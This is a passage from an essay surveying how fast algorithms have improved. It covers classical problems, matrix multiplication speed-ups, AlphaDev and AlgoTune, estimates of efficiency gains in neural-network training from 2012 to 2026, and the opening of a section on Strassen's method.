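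### How many have reached their limits

Liu tested the explanation about limits in a master's thesis supervised by Thompson. She searched the literature for lower bounds on the same 113 problems and found that the best known algorithm matched the lower bound, up to a constant factor, for 64% of them. For another 15%, the gap was less than a factor of n. She concluded that more than three-quarters of the problems had optimal or near-optimal algorithms, and that the slowdown might be a sign of success.

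This is the best systematic support for the sceptic's claim that common problems already have near-optimal algorithms, but it is weaker than the headline suggests, for several reasons.

A gap smaller than n can still be large. Liu's category includes gaps of log n, but it would also include a gap of √n. For a million items, log n is about 20 and √n is 1,000.

Her 64% also includes NP-hard problems such as the travelling salesman problem, for which she treats exponential time as a matching lower bound. But P ≠ NP would rule out only polynomial-time algorithms for these problems, and the sceptic had conceded that an algorithm could be practical without running in polynomial time. Among the 82 problems with polynomial upper and lower bounds, the share with matching bounds is slightly lower, at 61% (50 problems).

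About 15% of the lower bounds were conditional. Some assume the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which is false if the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. One of these bounds concerned edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one string into another. A method from 1968 takes about n² steps for strings of length n, and in 2015 two teams showed that no much faster method could exist if SETH held. Since the refutation in October 2026, that argument no longer supports the bound, although the bound may still be true.

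The sceptic's examples are among the least settled. For greatest common divisors, linear programming and determinants, Liu lists only the trivial lower bound, which is the time needed to read the input. The same is true of integer multiplication, except on machines that must produce each digit of the answer before reading further. The sceptic would have had a stronger case with sorting, or with one of the 32 problems whose best algorithms take time proportional to n, the least possible.

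The limits don't fully explain the slowdown either. If 36% of the problems still had a gap and 7% improved in the 2010s, at most about a fifth of those with room to improve did so. In the 1970s, a third of all known problems improved, even counting any that were already optimal. The remaining improvements had probably also become harder to find, or fewer people were looking for them.

### What asymptotic scores leave out

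Sherry and Thompson's rules exclude much of what makes software faster, including approximate answers, methods that work well on typical inputs, savings in memory, and work divided among several processors. Sherry and Thompson also count no improvement if a new algorithm takes 2^n steps instead of 2^(2n), because both are far too slow on the large inputs they consider. Under these rules, better SAT solvers would not count, and neither would most of the 3,300-fold gain in linear programming between 1988 and 2004.

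Dropping constant factors could also make the scores too high, if algorithms with better growth rates tended to have larger constants. Sherry and Thompson checked this by counting the steps in published descriptions of the first and last algorithms in each family, which they could do for 65% of families. The improvements were almost the same with and without the constants. Fast matrix multiplication, with its notoriously large constants, seems to be an exception. Sherry and Thompson acknowledge, however, that constants are hardest to count in such complicated algorithms.

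The check counts steps in a written description, but two programs with the same number of steps can run at very different speeds because some steps take much longer than others on a real machine. A processor can add two numbers in a fraction of a nanosecond if it already holds them, but fetching a number from main memory can take about a hundred nanoseconds.

### Six hours or four-tenths of a second

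The best-known demonstration comes from *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (*Science*, 2020), in which Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues argued that as transistors stop shrinking, computers will have to get faster through better software, algorithms and hardware design. People often quote their main example, multiplying two large matrices, as a speed-up of about 60,000 times.

MIT's course on fast software uses a version of this example, and Schardl (2023), one of the article's co-authors, has taught from the same timings. Chen (2025) goes through the example step by step in *Software Performance Engineering*. The matrices have 4,096 rows and columns, and the machine has 18 processor cores. Every version of the program uses the schoolbook method, which takes about 137 billion additions and multiplications.

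| Version | Time in seconds | Total speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Three nested loops in Python | 21,042 | 1 |
| The same loops in Java | 2,387 | 9 |
| The same loops in C | 1,156 | 18 |
| Loops in a different order | 178 | 118 |
| Compiler told to optimise | 55 | 385 |
| Work shared among 18 cores | 3.04 | 6,921 |
| Matrices divided into blocks | 1.30 | 16,197 |
| Compiler told to use vector instructions | 0.70 | 30,272 |
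| Vector instructions written by hand | 0.39 | 53,292 |
| Intel's own library, for comparison | 0.41 | 51,497 |

Python is slow because an interpreter carries out each statement as the program runs, whereas a C compiler translates the whole program into machine instructions beforehand. Changing the order of the loops helps because the computer stores each matrix row by row and fetches neighbouring numbers together. The original inner loop goes down a column and uses only one number from each batch, while the better one goes along a row and uses them all. The slowest of the six possible orders takes about 17 times as long as the fastest. Dividing the matrices into blocks lets the processor reuse numbers while they are still in its small, fast memory, and a vector instruction performs the same operation on several numbers at once.

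The baseline is deliberately inefficient, since anyone who regularly multiplies large matrices in Python calls a library written in a faster language. A factor of 18 comes from using processor cores that had been idle, which reduces the waiting time but not the amount of work. The speed-up per core is about 3,000.

A programmer who starts from Intel's library has very little room left to improve speed. The machine can perform at most 836 billion operations a second, and the fastest version reaches 352 billion, so it could become at most 2.4 times faster without a method that needs fewer operations. Chen warns students that matrix multiplication is an exception, because other programs usually start from better code and have less room to improve.

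In *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, John Wentworth describes a smaller test. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took 130 to 140 seconds with three loops in Python and about 0.04 seconds with NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work, a speed-up of more than 3,000-fold. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) found a similar factor of 2,992. These tests again compare naive code with a tuned library, so they measure how much time the library saves.

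Wentworth's other examples are more relevant because they concern code people were using. He recalls a function in a popular machine-learning library that learned translations by counting how often an English and a French word appeared in matching sentences. For each of 900 million possible word pairs, it searched all 100,000 sentence pairs, which took about 90 trillion checks. Going through the sentences once and counting only the word pairs that occurred took about 10 million steps, nine million times fewer. He also says he sped up two other functions in the library more than 1,000-fold, and found a published Facebook method that took n⁴ steps when n² would have been enough.

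These are one programmer's recollections, chosen because they were striking. But they show that widely used software can run a bad algorithm even when an optimal one is known, and that fixing it requires no new discovery. Neither Sherry and Thompson nor Liu could measure this.

NumPy passes products of matrices of floating-point numbers (those with a decimal point) to heavily tuned libraries, but multiplies integer matrices with plain loops. *A Modified Strassen Algorithm to Accelerate Numpy Large Matrix Multiplication* presents a method that is 8 to 30 times faster than NumPy on large integer matrices and no faster on floating-point ones. It repeatedly divides the matrices into blocks with Strassen's method, which uses seven block products instead of eight at each level, and leaves the small blocks to NumPy. Saving one product in eight would take about 16 levels to give an eightfold speed-up,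 and the method uses only several. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from working on blocks small enough to stay in fast memory, which the tuned floating-point code already did.

### Short sorts

Sorting a handful of items is one of the most heavily studied problems in programming. Programs that sort long lists break them into short ones, so they run the routines for three, four or five items many times. In 2023, AlphaDev, an AI system built by Google DeepMind, found faster versions of these routines. Google DeepMind (2023) announced that it had surpassed algorithms "honed by scientists and engineers over decades".

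*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes how AlphaDev treats programming as a single-player game. Each move adds a processor instruction to the program. The system earns points when the program sorts its test inputs correctly, and more when the program is short or fast. A neural network learns from many games which moves are promising.

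For sorting exactly three items, AlphaDev's routine needed 17 instructions, while the best one written by people needed 18. For four items it matched the human record of 28, and for five it needed 42 instead of 46. One saving came where the program computed the smallest of three numbers A, B and C. An earlier step had already ensured that B was no larger than C, so the program only needed to find the smaller of A and B. The lower bound for sorting still holds, because it applies to the number of comparisons and AlphaDev saved other instructions.

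AlphaDev cut the time by 4 to 6% for sorting routines that accept up to three, four or five items. The baseline was competent, and even an extensive search by a capable system improved it only slightly. AlphaDev's program for decoding integers stored in a varying number of bytes took a third of the time of the human-written one. That routine had probably received less attention than sorting.

Other reports gave much larger figures for sorting. According to *AI Builds Better Sorting Algorithms*, new code in a standard C++ library sorted four integers 2.8 times as fast as the old code and five integers 3.4 times as fast. But AlphaDev's routine for four items was no shorter than the best human one, so most of the 2.8-fold gain probably came from replacing library code that was worse than what people already knew how to write. The new code took about 10% less time for 16 integers and 1% less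 for 262,144, because the short routines do only a small part of a long sort.

### Code that AI systems have sped up

AlgoTune (2025) examines the same question across a wider range of software. It gives language models 154 tasks from mathematics, physics and computing, such as compressing files, encrypting data and solving equations. For each task, the model must write code that produces correct results faster than a reference program. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI benchmarks, the reference programs come from popular libraries such as SciPy and scikit-learn, and models can time and revise their code until they run out of budget. The programmer Ciro Santilli puts the budget at a dollar per task.

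In the March 2026 results, GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 2.05, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 2.02. Companies have since released considerably stronger models, so these scores are best read as a minimum for what AI can do.

A score of 2 can include much larger speed-ups on some tasks, because the score is a harmonic mean, which gives most weight to the tasks that barely improve. If a model made half the tasks infinitely fast and left the other half unchanged, it would score exactly 2. The score is the overall speed-up of a program that originally spent equal time on every task, so it follows Amdahl's law. Taking the best result for each task from any model would raise the score only to about 3.3.

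Speed-ups on individual tasks vary far more. The best result was less than 10% faster than the reference on 19 tasks and at least 100 times faster on 32. The median speed-up was about sevenfold.

| Task | Best speed-up |
|---|---|
| SHA-256 hashing (computing a short fingerprint of a file) | 1.00 |
| Cholesky factorisation of a matrix | 1.36 |
| File compression with gzip | 1.38 |
| Matrix multiplication | 1.68 |
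| Minimum spanning tree (the cheapest network joining all points) | 27 |
| Linear programs for planning under uncertainty | 1,016 |
| Differential equations for the spread of an epidemic | 3,084 |

Many large systems depend on fast hashing, compression and matrix routines, which programmers have spent decades tuning. In the epidemic task, the reference implementation probably spends most of its time calling a short Python function at every step of the calculation, and compiling that function removes the delay. Santilli looked through some of the results and found that the models mostly compiled slow code, switched to faster libraries or used more parallel hardware. He was not very impressed by the algorithms themselves.

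Specialists wrote the libraries used as baselines, and many people rely on them. But the libraries have to handle every kind of input, while the models could write code for just one kind. Some of the gains may also come from reducing overhead rather than from better mathematics. AlgoTune's published example converts its data from Python lists into a matrix and back, and overhead like that could explain why the best result for one standard matrix factorisation was 35 times faster while matrix multiplication gained so little.

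The large gains are of limited use to a self-improving AI because each can happen only once. After someone has turned the Python loops into code as fast as Intel's, the next programmer can speed it up by at most a factor of 2.4. Companies also have the strongest reason to tune the programs that cost them most to run, so neglected code probably accounts for a smaller share of computing time than of the world's software. However, skilled programmers are expensive, and until recently it made little sense to pay one to speed up a program that used a few hundred dollars of computing a year, but it does make sense when an attempt costs a dollar.

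## Efficiency gains in training neural networks, 2012 to 2026

Several teams have estimated that the computation needed to train a model to a given standard falls by more than half each year, which is faster than the average linear programming solver improved between 1988 and 2004. We might expect slower progress here than in neglected library code, because training and running models are the largest computing expenses in AI and companies already have strong reasons to tune the software. How much of this progress could continue on fixed hardware depends on whether it came from new methods, better data, or methods that work better with more computing power.

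### Where the time goes

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. In a language model, the formula takes a passage of text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. To train the model, a computer runs the formula on a batch of text, works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the prediction error, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It then repeats this with the next batch.

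Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication, because the parameters form large matrices and so does each batch of text. Training a standard model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D additions and multiplications. Of the six operations per parameter per token, two are for making the prediction and four are for working out how to change the parameters. A model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations.

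Training can become more efficient if each matrix multiplication is faster or if the model needs fewer of them. Amdahl's law limits the gain from faster multiplication. If multiplication takes 80% of the time and becomes three times faster, the total time falls to 20% + 27% = 47% of the original, which makes training about 2.1 times faster. Even if multiplication took no time, training would be only five times faster. In practice, the share can be lower than 80%. In 2021 Andrei Ivanov and colleagues measured the training of BERT, a Google language model from 2018. Matrix multiplication made up 99.8% of the operations but only 61% of the running time, because the other steps spend most of their time moving data to and from memory.

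Reducing the number of multiplications has no such limit. A training method that learns as much from half the text halves nearly all the work and the time spent waiting. Most estimates of progress therefore count the operations needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

### Three estimates for 2012 to 2023

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown retrained later models and counted the operations each needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 program that started the boom in neural networks. AlexNet classifies photographs from a collection called ImageNet, and its top five guesses include the correct label 79.1% of the time. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet to reach that accuracy, so the number required had halved every 16 months. It made 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and did half as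 much work on each pass. Over the same period, Moore's law would have made chips about 11 times more efficient.

The measured gain depends on the accuracy target. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, showed that choosing an easier or harder target could change the estimated rate of progress about tenfold. Old models need little computation to reach an easy target, but might never reach a hard one, however much they use.

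Erdil and Besiroglu avoided relying on one target by fitting a statistical model to published results for more than a hundred image classifiers. The model predicts accuracy from computation, data and year. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the same approach to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law, an equation fitted to the results of many training runs:

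L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the prediction error, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. The error falls as the model and its training data grow. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods make each parameter and token more effective every year, as if N and D were growing at a steady rate. If the effective size of both doubled every 17 months, the efficiency of computation would double every 8.5 months. They estimated that efficiency doubled every 8.4 months, with an interval of about 5 to 14 months. They also found that growth in computing power had contributed more to performance than better methods had.

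Later developers usually had both better methods and bigger budgets, so the effects of the two are hard to separate in data like these. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, described the problem in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI's newsletter. His model had assumed that all laboratories were equally good at any one time, which was clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill had argued that the true rate of growth could be up to nine times slower.

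### Gains that grow with scale

If efficiency really improved that fast, the gains from individual inventions should combine to match the total. The estimate by Ho and colleagues implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without well-known improvements, and found that most of them saved less than half the computation. Combining all the improvements they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains. Even with generous allowances for improvements they did not test, the total gain at small scale stayed below 100-fold.

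A comparison of two designs at several sizes revealed most of the missing gain. The LSTM, the standard design for language models until about 2017, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. The Transformer, which replaced it, compares each token directly with earlier ones. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to match a Transformer at a fairly high level of error, and 29 times as much at a lower level. For a training run of about 10^22 operations, typical of notable models in 2023, the extrapolated advantage of an early Transformer over an LSTM was 352-fold. The Transformer is therefore like an algorithm with a better growth rate, whose advantage increases with the size of the input.

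Another gain that depends on scale came from correcting a mistake. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended that developers use most of any additional computing power to make models larger. In 2022, a team at DeepMind showed that the amount of training text should grow just as fast as the model. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction, often called Chinchilla after DeepMind's model, had improved efficiency 3.7-fold by 2023. Everything else they included contributed a combined factor of 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

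These figures rely on a very long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used about 100,000 times less computation than the 2023 runs to which the results are extrapolated. A small error in the slope would change the figure of 352 considerably. However, the two gains still made up most of the total when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slopes by 25%.

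If they are right, much of the measured progress was a by-product of larger training runs. Steven Byrnes gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a LessWrong post from February 2026. Suppose developers had switched to Transformers in 2018 and then invented nothing until 2025, while their training runs kept growing. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold in that time, the usual methods would give a rate of algorithmic progress of about 39% a year. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point about recent models. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all against a plain Transformer.

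According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If this computation stopped growing, the advantage of existing methods over earlier ones would stop growing too. A new method that scales better would still bring an immediate gain, but developers might need large experiments to find it.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) and his colleagues examined that last problem by reviewing improvements in several families of language models and testing some on a model with about 165 million parameters. Layer normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range), rotary embeddings (a way to represent word order) and FlashAttention (a faster way to carry out one step) help at every scale, and together they made training 3.5 times more efficient. The Transformer itself made training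 10 to 50 times more efficient at large scale. Josephson estimates that advances which need a lot of computation account for perhaps 99% of the total effect, and concludes that limits on hardware would slow the search for better algorithms.

His example of a company that did well with limited hardware is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer subject to US export controls. The final training run of its V3 model took 2.8 million processor-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Much of the saving came from a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only about 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token. This shows that a developer can save a lot of computation without better chips. But DeepSeek still needed thousands of processors, and Josephson argues its most important methods work best at large scale.

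The researcher Tom Davidson objects that developers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of advanced chips. If both points are right, a laboratory could still make further progress on its existing hardware, but they suggest that progress would be harder for anyone starting with much less.

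### Better data

The scaling law treats every token as equally useful, so an estimate based on it counts gains from better text as algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data produced most of the gains. Developers used to train on whatever text they could collect from the web. They now filter it heavily, choose the mixture carefully, pay experts to write examples, and use existing models to generate more. The Epoch AI essay finds this plausible, partly because the algorithms have changed so little. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and tenfold progress each year would imply a million-fold difference in efficiency between two fairly similar designs.

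In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han trained small models using combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, both from 2019 to 2025. They then compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10^19 operations, the newest text reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

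Patel and Han report a combined gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is less than the 44-fold gain that multiplying the separate figures of 12 and 3.7 would give. They note that their result may not apply to leading models, because small models have little capacity and so benefit more from carefully chosen text, and because many changes to recipes were meant to keep very large training runs stable. Most of the collections they tested were also different selections from the same archive of web pages, and better selection from a fixed archive can bring only limited gains.

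In 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2. By early 2026, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project could match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better training text for 8, better learning methods for 5 and better use of the hardware for 2.5. These are guesses chosen to fit the total, but they show how a large fall in cost can include only a modest improvement in algorithms.

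### Catching up, and the price of an answer

Some newer estimates are much higher. Aaron Scher's *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, posted in December 2025, looks at how quickly later developers match an earlier model with less training computation. According to Epoch AI, the median of his estimates is 16-fold a year. His overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

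Estimates of this kind use few models, so a single pair can distort them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) discusses an extreme case. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. The two companies had developed their models at the same time by different methods, so the difference does not measure a month's progress. Treating it that way would imply a 240-million-fold gain each year, whereas the paper's main estimate is sixfold a year.

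Catching up is also easier than going first, because a developer can train a small model to imitate a larger one, a method called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance and took 3% as much computation to train, but that figure leaves out the computation used to train BERT itself. A catch-up rate therefore shows how soon developers with less computation can match today's capabilities, and may overstate how quickly a leading laboratory could reach new ones on the same hardware.

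The fastest well-measured decline is in the cost of using models. Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The decline is fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to about 4.7-fold a year two years later.

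A price can fall because chips get cheaper, competition squeezes profits or investors subsidise users. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* points out that the effect of competition ends once the price has fallen to the cost of supply. To exclude the effect of competition, *The Price of Progress* (2025), another study led by Gundlach, looked at open models, which any company can run. It also removed the effect of cheaper hardware, and the remaining gain was about threefold a year. Byrnes thinks most of that came from distillation.

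| Estimate | What became cheaper | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training an image classifier to AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training image classifiers, many levels of accuracy | 2.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Training language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, adding up known inventions as training runs grow | 2.1-fold |
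| Patel and Han | Training small language models, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training a model to a given general capability | 6-fold |
| Scher, median | Matching an earlier model | 16-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running open models, without hardware gains | 3-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | The price users pay for a given score | 13-fold |

The first seven rows cover the efficiency of training a model, and the last two cover the efficiency of running one. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that running efficiency matters more for automated research, because it determines how much work a fixed number of chips can do. But running models more efficiently does not by itself make the best model any better. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho guesses that training efficiency improves about tenfold a year when later stages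 of training are included, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. That range is so wide that it hardly narrows down how much improvement is still possible.

### Making the arithmetic faster

Counts of operations also leave out improvements that let the same operations run in less time. Hernandez and Brown mention a public contest in which the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. The number of operations needed to reach that accuracy had fallen only about tenfold. Better use of the chips, newer chips and cheaper rental accounted for much of the difference.

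FlashAttention, published by Tri Dao and colleagues in 2022, is the best-known improvement of this kind. In the attention step, a Transformer gives each token a score for every token it might draw on, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to take an average. A text of 8,192 tokens produces a table of 67 million scores, and a model computes many such tables. The usual program wrote each table to the processor's main memory, read it back to compute the weights, then wrote the weights to memory and read them back to take the average.

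FlashAttention divides the table into blocks that fit in the small memory on the chip, which is about ten times faster than main memory, so it never stores the whole table. It keeps running totals from which it computes the final average, and rescales them if a later block contains a much larger score. During training it recomputes some scores because this takes less time than fetching them. The result is the same apart from rounding, but the method does slightly more arithmetic and moves much less data to and from main memory. Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 up to three times as fast as a popular implementation, but beat a highly tuned version of BERT by only 15%. FlashAttention saves time rather than operations, so Josephson's 3.5-fold figure seems to mix the two.

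AI systems have started to find such improvements themselves. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose changes to a program. It runs and automatically scores each new version, then gives the best ones back to the models to change further. One task was to choose how to divide matrices into blocks for a multiplication routine used in training Google's Gemini models. AlphaEvolve's rule made the routine 23% faster on average than it was with the engineers' rule, and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%, so the routine must have taken only about 5% of that time. AlphaEvolve also made a version of FlashAttention up to 32.5% faster, although specialists had already tuned it.

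AlphaEvolve took days instead of months to find a 1% saving, which is worth a lot of money on a large training run. But improvements of this kind have a limit. If a training run uses 40% of a chip's maximum speed, perfect code can make it at most 2.5 times faster. Developers can also store numbers with fewer bits, but never with fewer than one. Byrnes adds that engineers often work hard just to keep efficiency from falling, since larger groups of chips are harder to keep busy. If use of the chips drops from 60% to 40% after an expansion and engineers bring it back to 60%, the 1.5-fold gain is real, but anyone who also counts the additional chips in full will count that gain twice.

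### Is there a lower bound on training?

Nobody has proved a useful lower bound on the computation needed to train a capable model. Erdil and Besiroglu note that researchers generally have to train a given model just to find out how many steps it needs to reach a given accuracy.

Some parts of training have known lower bounds. Dao and colleagues proved that no exact attention method can achieve a better growth rate in main-memory traffic than FlashAttention for every size of on-chip memory. This bound covers only exact attention, so a developer can avoid it by using an approximation or a network without attention. In 2023 Josh Alman and Zhao Song showed that even a close approximation takes about n² steps for n tokens when the attention scores can be large, but their proof relies on SETH, which was refuted in October 2026.

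Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in the late 1980s that finding the best parameters can be NP-complete even for a network with three artificial neurons. In practice, developers don't need the best parameters, and large networks are usually easier to train than tiny ones. The worst case is therefore a poor guide to how hard training usually is, as it is for the SAT formulas that engineers write.

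Other proofs cover only certain ways of learning, just as the lower bound for sorting by comparisons covers only algorithms that sort that way. Suppose each example is a string of 100 bits, and its label shows whether the number of 1s in some secret set of positions is odd or even. A program can treat the labels as equations and find the secret positions by elimination from little more than 100 examples. But any method that relies only on approximate averages over many examples needs an exponential number of steps. Ordinary neural network training works mostly from such averages, so it does very badly on this problem.

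The scaling law includes a term E, the "irreducible" error that remains however large the model and its training data become, and people sometimes read it as a limit. DeepMind's 2022 fit put E at about 1.69, which corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about 18% (a geometric mean). The error can't reach zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no model can know what comes after "my phone number is" for a stranger.

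The irreducible error, E, limits how good the predictions can be but doesn't determine how much computation they require. A fair coin has the highest irreducible error possible for two outcomes, yet the best prediction, 50% for each side, requires no computation. In a text that lists large numbers followed by their prime factors, the factors are completely predictable, but predicting them could take an enormous amount of computation. A training method that reached the same error with a thousandth of the computation would therefore be consistent with any value of E.

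The rest of the equation describes current methods, and a better method could change its constants. With DeepMind's constants, halving the part of the error above E takes about 90 times as much computation. E is also uncertain, and Ho and colleagues left it out of most versions of their model because they could not estimate it reliably from their data.

The limits on data are firmer. A million random ten-digit phone numbers contain about 33 million bits of information, or about four megabytes, so nobody can learn them all from a smaller file. The minimum for learning a skill is much less clear. Learning theorists have proved that some tasks require a number of examples proportional to the model's flexibility divided by the allowed error rate. Ignoring constants, that suggests hundreds of millions of examples for a network like AlexNet, with 60 million parameters and an error rate of about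 20%, but AlexNet learned from 1.28 million photographs. The proof concerns the hardest possible data, whereas real photographs have a lot of structure that makes them easier to learn from.

People learn language from far fewer words than models do. A child of about 13 has heard perhaps 100 million words, while developers train leading models on more than ten trillion tokens, around 100,000 times as many. The comparison is imperfect, because children also see and touch things and inherit a brain shaped by evolution. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that models have become much better at learning from limited data in recent years, and thinks developers have mainly given them more and better data. If so, models may be able to learn from far less data than they use now, but the past decade offers little evidence that researchers know how to achieve this.

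### Few, large and unrepeatable gains

A sceptic who accepts that no lower bound applies to training can still argue that past progress won't continue on fixed hardware. In Gundlach and colleagues' calculation, most of the gain came from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, and developers can make each of those changes only once. Byrnes estimates that all other improvements to the core learning method since 2018 have together given less than a tenfold gain, or about 30% a year. The gains from tuning for particular chips and from selecting the best pages in a fixed archive are also limited. On this view, efficiency appeared to grow exponentially mainly because companies kept buying more computers.

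However, two large gains in a decade are too few to show how many remain, and nothing known in 2016 would have let anyone predict the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues' analysis also stops at 2023, so it leaves out models trained to reason at length before answering. By one estimate, this training was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in training computation, although such models cost more to run. The Epoch AI essay adds that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, which is hard to explain by scale alone. Millidge attributes most past progress to data, but in 2025 he also saw signs that algorithms were beginning to contribute more, including new methods for adjusting parameters and for saving memory in the attention step.

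Automated researchers might also extend the gains from data. Patel and Han cite AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that many past improvements to training text are the kind an AI could find by trying different selections and measuring the results. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow rapid progress but not stop it. But each trial needs computing power, and a method that helps only large models may look useless in a small trial.

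Byrnes thinks researchers quickly get close to the best that any one approach to machine learning can achieve, and that this is why so little has changed since the Transformer. For the same reason, he expects that if someone invents a fundamentally different approach, it could go from a working prototype to very powerful AI quite suddenly.

The experiments that hold the amount of computation fixed are probably the best guide to how fast training would improve at a laboratory that kept its current approach and stopped adding hardware. They suggest that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, would become perhaps 30 to 60% more efficient each year, doubling in efficiency every one and a half to three years. Later stages, such as training models to reason, have probably improved faster, but companies publish too little about them for outsiders to measure the rate.

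## Matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform, 1965 to November 2026

Most of the arithmetic in AI training is matrix multiplication, so a much faster way to multiply matrices would speed up training without any new idea about how models learn. The sceptic did not expect one, because he thought the best growth rate known in 2011, just under n^2.4 for matrices with n rows, was already close to the minimum of n². In October and November 2026, an OpenAI model proved that the limit is n^(9/4), or n^2.25. OpenAI also released a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, and a proof that little further improvement is possible.

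### Seven products instead of eight

Each entry in the product of two matrices combines a row of the first with a column of the second. If the first matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the second has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the top left entry of the product is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. The product has four entries, and each takes two multiplications, so the schoolbook method takes eight.

According to Quanta Magazine (2021), Volker Strassen set out in 1969 to prove that eight were necessary, and found a way to do it with seven. Write the rows of the first matrix as a, b and c, d, and those of the second as e, f and g, h. Strassen's method computes these products:

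- p1 = (a + d)(e + h)
- p2 = (c + d)e
- p3 = a(f − h)
- p4 = d(g − e)
- p5 = (a + b)h
- p6 = (c − a)(e + f)
- p7 = (b − d)(g + h)

The top row of the answer is p1 + p4 − p5 + p7 and p3 + p5. The bottom row is p2 + p4 and p1 − p2 + p3 + p6. In the example, the seven products are 65, 35, −2, 8, 24, 22 and −30, so the top left entry is 65 + 8 − 24 − 30 = 19, as before.

The method takes 18 additions and subtractions instead of four, which isn't worthwhile when the letters stand for single numbers. But the letters can also stand for blocks of a larger matrix, and multiplying two large blocks takes far longer than adding them. A program can then use the same method for each of the seven block products, as Karatsuba's method does with long numbers. A program can halve matrices with 1,024 rows ten times, and for that size Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*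 gives 1,073,741,824 products (8^10) for the schoolbook method and 282,475,249 (7^10) for Strassen's.

The number of products grows as n^2.807, because each doubling of n multiplies it by seven. The number of additions grows at the same rate, because each level has seven times as many blocks as the one above, each with a quarter as many entries. The additions increase the constant factor but don't change the exponent.

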